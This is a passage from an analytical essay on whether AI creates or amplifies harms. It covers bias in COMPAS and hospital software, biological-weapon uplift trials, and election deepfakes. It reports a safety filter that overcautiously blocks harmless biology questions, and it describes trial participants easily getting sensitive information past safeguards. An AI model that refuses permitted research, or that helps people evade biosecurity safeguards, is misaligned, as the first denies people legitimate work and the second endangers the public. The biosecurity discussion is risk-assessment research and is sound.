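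The disagreement is also older than COMPAS. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists argued over how to tell whether an admissions or employment test was fair to Black applicants, and in 1971 Richard Darlington showed that several of their definitions contradicted one another. Software made the trade-off easier to see in the courts. Arvind Narayanan (2026) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that bias is fairly easy to measure in one central system, and much harder to measure when the decisions are spread across many people who leave few usable records.

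The result of the flawless-system test depends on what "flawless" means. A program that predicted the future perfectly would make no false positives, so the gap would disappear and the complaint would look like an ordinary one about errors. More realistically, a flawless risk score is one that works as intended, and it still gives only a probability. If 60% of the people with a given score reoffend, as the software's maker promised, the other 40% do not. The gap remains under this reading, so it is an exposed conflict.

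Several other complaints about COMPAS do not depend on how fairness is defined. One is that the data record new charges rather than new crimes, and American police clear fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch all the reoffenders in one group and only four in five in the other. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, as in the example above, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Chouldechova warns that such differences could make any test of the software's fairness misleading. Software trained on such records would carry a bias in policing into bail and sentencing, which would be an amplified harm. Nobody can tell from the Broward data how large that harm is.

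Another complaint is secrecy. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the calculations private, so defendants could see their scores but not check them. Judges can also hide their reasons, but a lawyer can ask a judge to explain a sentence and can appeal if the explanation is poor. Trade secrecy makes the existing problem of hidden reasons worse, and a court could remove this added harm by refusing to use any formula the defence cannot inspect.

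Courts have also used the scores for purposes their designer did not intend. Paul Zilly stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had created the software, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge reduced the term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that without COMPAS. By the but-for test, the score added six months to the original sentence. This is emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only if such mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, but it harmed Zilly either way.

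One man's case does not show that COMPAS made sentences harsher or more unequal overall. Finding the marginal risk requires comparing courts that used the software with courts that did not, and the results could go either way. ProPublica instead compared Black defendants with white defendants. Virginia began using a different risk tool for nonviolent offenders in 2002, and by 2014 its judges were sending nearly half of the offenders they assessed with it to alternatives to prison. The growth of the state's prison population also slowed, although many other things could have caused that. Chouldechova, who helped show that these tools can have unequal effects, also cites a large literature in which statistical predictions tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

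### A design error in health care

American health systems used software to pick patients for programmes that offered extra help, such as more nursing time. The software used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for about 50,000 Black and white patients at a large hospital. The software predicted costs well for both groups, so it was accurate by that measure.

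The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help, but the algorithm used spending as a measure of need. At a given level of illness, less money was spent on Black patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Among the patients it ranked high enough to be selected automatically for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If it had ranked equally ill patients equally, the share of Black patients in that group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

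Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84%, measured as the number of extra chronic illnesses Black patients had compared with white patients who had the same score. People could recognise this as an improvement without choosing between rival definitions of fairness, because hardly anyone thinks a programme for sick people should favour healthier ones. The objection fails the flawless-system test because it disappears once the software measures what the hospital intended.

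In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, a preexisting inequality entered the system through a technical choice. The software amplified the harm if it gave Black patients less help than the hospital's earlier selection method would have. Comparing the original software with the repaired version measures the effect of the design error, but not the effect of using software in the first place. That comparison is enough for an engineer deciding whether to fix the program.

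A system can also have a design error and different base rates between groups. If one group were actually sicker than another, a repaired algorithm would still have unequal error rates, for the same mathematical reason as COMPAS. The hospital could correct the measure of illness immediately, but it would still have to decide what to do about the remaining inequality.

### Biases that AI adds

COMPAS and the hospital software picked up existing inequalities from records. More recent experiments have tested for biases that grow when people and AI systems learn from each other, or that would make no sense without AI.

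Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested the first possibility in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants did the task and saw the network's answers, their own judgements drifted towards sadness, from about 50% to 56%. There was no comparable drift when other people took the network's place. Accurate AI systems made participants more accurate.

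Judging faces in a laboratory matters little by itself, but another of their experiments used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants picked which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, which mostly showed white men. Afterwards, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. This is clear evidence that such pictures can strengthen a stereotype, but the experiment did not test how long the effect lasts. The effect is an amplified harm if it persists and changes how people treat job applicants.

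A 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. People who worked alone, or with unbiased recommendations, selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch biased recommendations, but this result suggests that the reviewer may adopt them instead. The researchers built the bias into the simulated system, so the 90% figure measures how far people defer to AI, not how biased real hiring software is.

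Language models also favour text written by language models, a bias that could not have existed before them. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The researchers swapped the order of the options because models often favour whichever comes first. They also asked 13 human judges to choose, since a preference for the AI's text might only mean that it was better written.

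| Item described | AI chose the description by GPT-4 | Human judges chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

For products, the gap between the models' preference for AI-written text and the human judges' preference is very large. For papers and films, most of the judges also preferred the AI's text, so only part of the models' preference counts as bias, and 13 judges are too few to measure that part precisely. The models were also older than those in use in late 2026.

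This bias is likely to matter in job applications, since applicants use chatbots to write them and employers use chatbots to read them. When Jiannan Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own CVs. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

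If honest applicants lose jobs because software prefers text written by software, that is a good candidate for a harm AI creates. The broader advantage of having help with an application is much older, since applicants have long paid for professionally written CVs. So far, the evidence for the narrower claim comes from simulations. An employer could test it on its own software by submitting pairs of CVs with the same qualifications, one written by a person and the other rewritten by a chatbot.

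### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan argues that much of this research asks the wrong question, because fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people it decides about. On this view, an algorithm is one part of that system, and its error rates are at best loosely related to what happens to people.

A study of Kentucky found that when the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, Black and white defendants had similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because of the scores themselves, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it.

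Narayanan also thinks that looking for disparities between groups distracts people from other injustices. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, which many people object to regardless of race. Similarly, vendors of hiring software advertise audits showing that their products treat groups equally, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers test whether the products can identify good workers. Software that chose candidates at random would pass a bias audit. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one product gave the same candidate a much higher score. Narayanan calls fairness research in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because employers use the software to cover up a hiring process that already did not work.

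In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the neighbourhoods it chose. A researcher could write a definition of fairness that required Amazon to close all, half or none of that gap. Narayanan thinks that how far a company must make up for a country's history is a political question for public debate, and that a mathematical definition only hides the choice.

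A good reply to the charge of a category error is that safety belongs to a whole car and its driver, but engineers still test brake pads because a bad one can cause a crash. Obermeyer and colleagues tested a component, found a fault that kept sick people from getting help, and showed how to repair it. Narayanan accepts that there are other cases like this. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program after finding it was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool that marked out people from poorer areas. He also agrees that fairness measures can serve as warnings, but thinks nobody should treat them as rules a system must satisfy. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* takes much the same position, and adds that any imperfect predictor will trigger at least one warning in any standard set when base rates differ.

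Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, wrote the chapter paired with Narayanan's. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise her as arguing that making algorithms fair is a morally important aim, even though no system can be completely fair. Narayanan's argument does not refute this, because an aim can guide improvements without being fully achievable.

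The conflict also remains when the whole system is considered instead of the algorithm alone, because the impossibility results apply to any imperfect way of predicting risk. A court with better judges, open formulas and generous appeals would still have to choose between equally reliable labels and equal error rates, unless it relied less on prediction. Narayanan's wider view is more useful here than another definition of fairness because it raises the question of how dangerous someone must be before a court may lock them up. In a study he cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify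 people who pose such a risk. If they are right, courts should detain far fewer defendants of every race. Critics can dispute the survey method, but the study addresses what the court does with a score, which neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had examined.

### Verdicts on bias

The different complaints lead to different verdicts, even when they concern the same software.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
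|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who do not reoffend get high-risk labels more often than white ones | Mainly an exposed conflict | Unequal base rates force a choice between kinds of fairness, for judges as well as software |
| COMPAS makes courts treat Black defendants worse than judges would alone | Not shown | The Broward data do not compare courts with and without the software |
| Software trained on arrest records passes on bias in policing | Probably an amplified harm | The mechanism is plausible, but the number of uncaught reoffenders in each group is unknown |
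| Defendants cannot check the formula behind their scores | Amplified harm | Judges' reasoning can be hidden too, but a trade secret is harder to challenge |
| Detaining people for crimes they might commit is unjust | Exposed conflict | The objection would remain if the scores were accurate and equal across races |
| Hospital software gave Black patients less help than equally ill white patients | Amplified harm, if earlier methods were fairer | The software treated cost as illness, an error its maker could correct |
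| AI systems strengthen people's existing stereotypes | Amplified harm in experiments | Image generators and biased recommendations changed people's choices, but nobody knows for how long |
| Software rejects applicants because a person wrote their applications | Created harm in simulations | The preference for AI-written text needs AI on both sides, and no study here measured real hiring |

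## Biological misuse

The Broward County records included no courts that worked without COMPAS. For biological weapons, researchers can measure AI's uplift by comparing people who work with and without it on a harmless task that requires similar skills. These experiments, called human uplift studies, typically use randomised trials, according to a paper led by the research institute RAND and quoted by Signature Science (2026), a company that designs some of the experiments.

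An experiment can test only part of a harm claim such as "By 2030, people with an undergraduate science degree who use chatbots will be more likely to make a known biological weapon and kill people with it than if they had only internet search." Suppose that without AI, 100 people would seriously try this over a decade and one would succeed. If chatbots made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of attacks would be 1.4. If chatbots also led another 50 people to try, it would be 2.1. An uplift trial can estimate how much chatbots raise the chance of success, but not how many more people would try.

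A trial's design also limits what it can show. Novices need explanations that experts don't, but experts are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Written plans are easy to grade, but someone with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. A trial with few participants can miss a large effect. If a trial runs for a long time, people may have stopped using the models it tested by the time it ends.

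### Plans on paper

The early studies tested planning, with models far weaker than those of late 2026. In January 2024 RAND published an exercise in which small teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month, OpenAI reported a test with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI later ran a similar test on GPT-4o, including a version trained to answer risky questions without refusing.

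OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. The study gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

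That is a very large effect, but ten of the participants did all the written and multiple-choice work, and everyone knew which condition they were in. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time.

Developers' own trials have been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that the notable uplift in such trials was one reason Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus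 4.

Anthropic ran two more uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk tests in that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), reports results from the virology trial. Plans that people wrote with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the earlier Opus 4.6. The control group earned 27% of the marks, and the best result, 68%, came from Mythos Preview working as an agent. The help with written plans is therefore real and growing, but even the better plans contained several errors that could each have been serious.

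### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to practical work. Earlier laboratory studies had been short or tiny. One of them, the pilot *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without AI.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants in both groups worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five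 tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff taught them safety but no techniques. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells: 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which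 makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The low completion rates left the main comparison with little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The results make a gain that large unlikely for these models and users, but they don't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

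Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What has changed since mid-2025

Many people took the result as evidence that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from working in a laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found another cause. One task began with a planning step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen the right materials because their requests included them. But according to their notebooks, only 29 had used the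 right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so 41% is an upper estimate of how often the others would have succeeded with good advice.

Much of the bad advice came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Because they tested the advice and not people following it, the reanalysis gives reason to expect more uplift in a new trial but doesn't prove it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that security experts rely too much on inexperience as a defence in any case, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

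Other findings point the opposite way. The trial gave novices a laboratory and supplies and never required them to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face problems that they did not. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. Test scores are also becoming a poorer guide. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer reveal anything about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder questions, which are thought to be more relevant to real risks.

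The best way to resolve this would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the original trial, recommends doing so regularly. Timing is an obstacle, because the trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February. METR notes that such thorough studies often don't fit developers' release schedules.

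Developers therefore have to decide without this evidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, but acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether this is true. Anthropic takes the same position in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI places GPT-5.6 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. These classifications are sensible precautions, but they do not measure uplift.

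### Help for experts

A trained biologist already has the skills the novices lacked, but AI might still help by saving time or replacing a colleague with rare expertise. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

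In another exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each biologist worked with someone skilled in using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. If the same holds for attacks, a group could manage with less specialised recruits. But with only five teams, one unusually good or bad plan could change the result.

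*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results for Anthropic's newest model. Thirteen of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan.

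These exercises had no control group, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the trials with novices. Participants had to guess what they would have achieved without AI, and people can guess badly. In the essay experiment, students without AI expected it to raise their later scores several times as much as it did.

Anthropic concludes that its models cannot yet replace the few experts who could develop a new kind of weapon. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas, was overoptimistic, and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. However, in June 2026 Anthropic described the decision on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, was concerned by how much that decision depends on labour-intensive tests with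 human participants. Mowshowitz agrees with the latest decision but doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

There is also evidence that trained people have tried to use AI for such work. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases from it in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers"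 using AI. The cases show that the demand exists, but not how much Claude added to what these scientists could already do.

### Design tools and DNA orders

Chatbots mainly give people knowledge that others already have, whereas biological design tools, AI models trained on molecules or genetic sequences, can propose things that nobody has made before. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition, describes an experiment in which a drug-design program, put to harmful use, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. It adds that many scientists still consider present safeguards sufficient. Those molecules were chemicals and existed only on a computer. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI to design the complete genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory.

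Such tools are most useful to people who can make and test what the software proposes, so at present they probably add more to an expert's abilities than to a novice's. The distinction between design tools and chatbots is also fading. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview did better on average than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists on a test of modelling genetic sequences. A future attack using a weapon that nobody could have designed without AI would be a created harm, while one using a slightly altered version of a known weapon would be an amplified harm.

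Most designs are harmless until someone obtains the DNA. Laboratories order it from companies, which can check each customer and compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms. This defence was weak long before chatbots. In 2006 journalists at the Guardian ordered a fragment of a deadly virus's DNA and received it by post. The screening guidelines the US government issued in 2010 were voluntary. Gounder still found gaps in DNA screening in September 2026.

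Weak screening is therefore an older problem, but AI can make it worse. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that the screening software missed many AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. They had worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. An attacker needs both the knowledge and the material, so under the NESS test a chatbot's advice and a careless supplier can each be a cause of the same attack. Better screening is an unusually worthwhile defence because it would also stop attackers who never used AI.

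### The bird flu papers

Knowledge that could help an attacker is often knowledge that scientists need to prevent disease. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed between people.

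That December, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that science depends on others being able to check results. Opponents thought no benefit to surveillance justified publishing instructions that nobody could take back. Some critics objected to the experiments themselves, because the virus might escape from a laboratory.

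Officials considered sending the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody found a practical way to choose the recipients. In January 2012, flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for about a year. That March, the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

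The split vote is a fairly good test of whether people would still disagree if the facts were settled. Eighteen advisers read the same paper, heard the same briefings and still disagreed. They may have differed partly over how likely misuse was, a factual question nobody could answer. But they also had to decide how much openness to give up for protection against an unlikely catastrophe, and no experiment could have settled that question.

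### When a safeguard blocks a scientist

AI companies now make similar decisions thousands of times a day, without a board or a public vote. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, much as officials in 2012 hoped to send the bird flu papers only to approved readers.

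When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's cautious safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes programmers and office workers who never ask about biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable passed a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model.

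Better engineering could stop Fable from blocking harmless homework questions, so that complaint would disappear if the system were flawless. Engineering could not distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's if both used the same words. Somebody would still have to decide whom to trust, and a verification scheme favours people with a recognised employer over independent scientists and small laboratories. Even with a perfect scheme, people would still disagree about whether a private company should decide who may do which research.

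Whether a refusal harms the scientist depends on the baseline. A biologist whom Fable turns away is no worse off than in a world without AI. But if the model answered everyone, the biologist would have a capable assistant, and patients might get a treatment sooner. As with the nurses' helpline, the answer depends on what people are entitled to expect.

Access is tightening elsewhere too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that a White House order of November 2025 requires strict controls on outside collaborators' access to data, and that the Chinese company Alibaba may be moving from open models to closed ones, though its motive appears to be profit rather than security. In 2025, the Microsoft researchers found a compromise by publishing their main findings and leaving the sensitive data with an independent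 organisation that checks who is asking for it. Nobody had managed to set up this kind of arrangement for the bird flu papers.

### Verdicts on biological misuse

The first four claims concern risks, so their verdicts describe what AI would contribute to an attack if one occurred.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots help novices make known biological weapons | Possible amplified harm, size unknown | Novices gained a lot on computer tasks but not clearly in the laboratory, and the models have improved since that trial |
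| Chatbots help trained scientists develop weapons | Probably an amplified harm | Experts report saving time and needing fewer specialists, but these exercises had no control group |
| AI design tools make entirely new weapons possible | Possible created harm | AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but a weapon would also need skilled people and a laboratory |
| DNA suppliers fill dangerous orders | Older weakness that AI can amplify | Screening had gaps before chatbots, and AI-designed proteins exposed another |
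| Safeguards keep legitimate researchers from useful knowledge | Exposed conflict | Scientists and security officials disagreed about the same trade-off over H5N1 in 2011 |

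## Misinformation

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which organises the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying it. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in a national election in 2023 or 2024, and some commentators predicted disaster. Their worry combines five claims:

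1. AI makes fake pictures, videos, recordings and articles cheaper to produce.
2. Those fakes change what people believe or how they vote.
3. Chatbots can talk people into different political views.
4. Chatbots state falsehoods themselves, without anyone intending it.
5. People disagree about what counts as misinformation and who should decide.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, heavy spending on AI-made advertisements shows that campaigns like these ads, but not that voters believe them.

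### What 78 deepfakes would have cost without AI

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the predictions with what happened in 2024. (A deepfake is a video, picture or recording that uses AI to show someone doing or saying something they did not.) They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They counted a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false, and 39 of the 78 cases met that standard.

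Many of the other cases were ordinary campaigning. Candidates and their supporters used AI for campaign material in 22 cases, and in 19 of them they apparently wanted to improve the material, not mislead anyone. One Californian candidate had lost his voice to laryngitis, so he typed messages and openly used a clone of his voice to read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

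For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to hire a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, all of them would have cost about $12,000. The best-known case was a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Everyone heard the same recording, so an impersonator could have made it almost as easily. Rules against such calls had existed for years, and regulators fined the man responsible $6 million.

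People also made many fakes without AI. Someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. Such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation that the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, recorded about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common as AI-generated content.

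This is good evidence that hardly any of these fakes depended on AI. It is weaker evidence about how AI affects the number of fakes, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for a campaign but not for a teenager, and 10,000 different fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million. The database also includes only cases that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have gaps, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries over a longer period. They count four financial scams that used politicians' faces separately, since a more convincing video may well help a swindler. Without the scams, 35 of 74 cases were deceptive.

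Fakes have become even easier to make since then. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute at New York University, asked popular AI tools for deceptive pictures, videos and audio about elections. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the tests, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool produced convincing fakes. These included a scene of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers repeated their image requests in October, ChatGPT consistently drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes, but Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. No voters took part, so the tests can't show whether such fakes fool anyone.

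A lower cost is one sign of an amplified harm, but a fake that nobody sees harms nobody, however cheap it was.

### Why more fakes may change little

The argument that supply matters less than people fear predates the 2024 elections. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, pointed out that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads. Most people see very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. Those users seek out false stories that anyone could find, often because they distrust institutions or strongly support a party, and they can already find as many as they want. Since AI doesn't give people more time to read, additional fakes mainly compete with existing ones for the same audience.

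The effect of better fakes is limited in a similar way, because AI can also help journalists and other reliable sources, which reach far more people than misinformation does. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that misinformation would gain overall only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. They concede that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets.

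The argument becomes clearer as a multiplication:

votes changed = people who see the fake × share who believe it × share of believers who vote differently

Suppose a million people see a fake, 10% believe it and 1% of those change their vote. The fake changes 1,000 votes. The cost of making it isn't part of this calculation. If AI doubles the number of fakes but people spend no more time looking at them, the total remains 1,000.

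Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concentrate on the last two factors. They argue that mass persuasion is difficult whatever tools a campaign uses, because party loyalty, social identity and circumstances shape most votes long before an advertisement appears. Candidates and groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet when Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, the average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. In another experiment, eight months of political advertisements sent to two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

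Other experiments show that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but barely change how people intend to vote. Simon and Altay use this to show that political attitudes are hard to change. It also means that a fake could mislead many people without changing how they vote. Someone who believes a false story that a candidate was involved in a hit-and-run has been misled even if they would never have voted for her, and the story has also damaged her reputation.

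Kapoor and Narayanan make much the same case about demand. A false story spreads best among people who already agree with its message and so need little convincing. They also describe earlier false alarms, such as OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its strongest GPT-2 models partly for fear of misinformation. But past false alarms are poor evidence about much more capable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan add that their account of demand may fit best where a race is close and polarised and the main parties are equally good at reaching voters, so that everyone has enough partisan material.

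The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI makes content cheaper to produce but not easier to distribute. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. They offered the stories to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and Ahmed quotes a researcher who said the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An operative who gets a story into a real newspaper reaches its readers without having to build an audience. Human writers could have done this too, but creating seven convincing correspondents would have taken them a lot of work. The case shows a way around the difficulty of distribution, but not how many people read or believed the stories.

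### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

A campaign can also pay for distribution. In 2026, American campaigns paid to show voters AI-made material on a scale no one could have predicted from the 2024 cases. As recently as November 2025, a study described by PolitiFact found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected journalists and the public to react badly.

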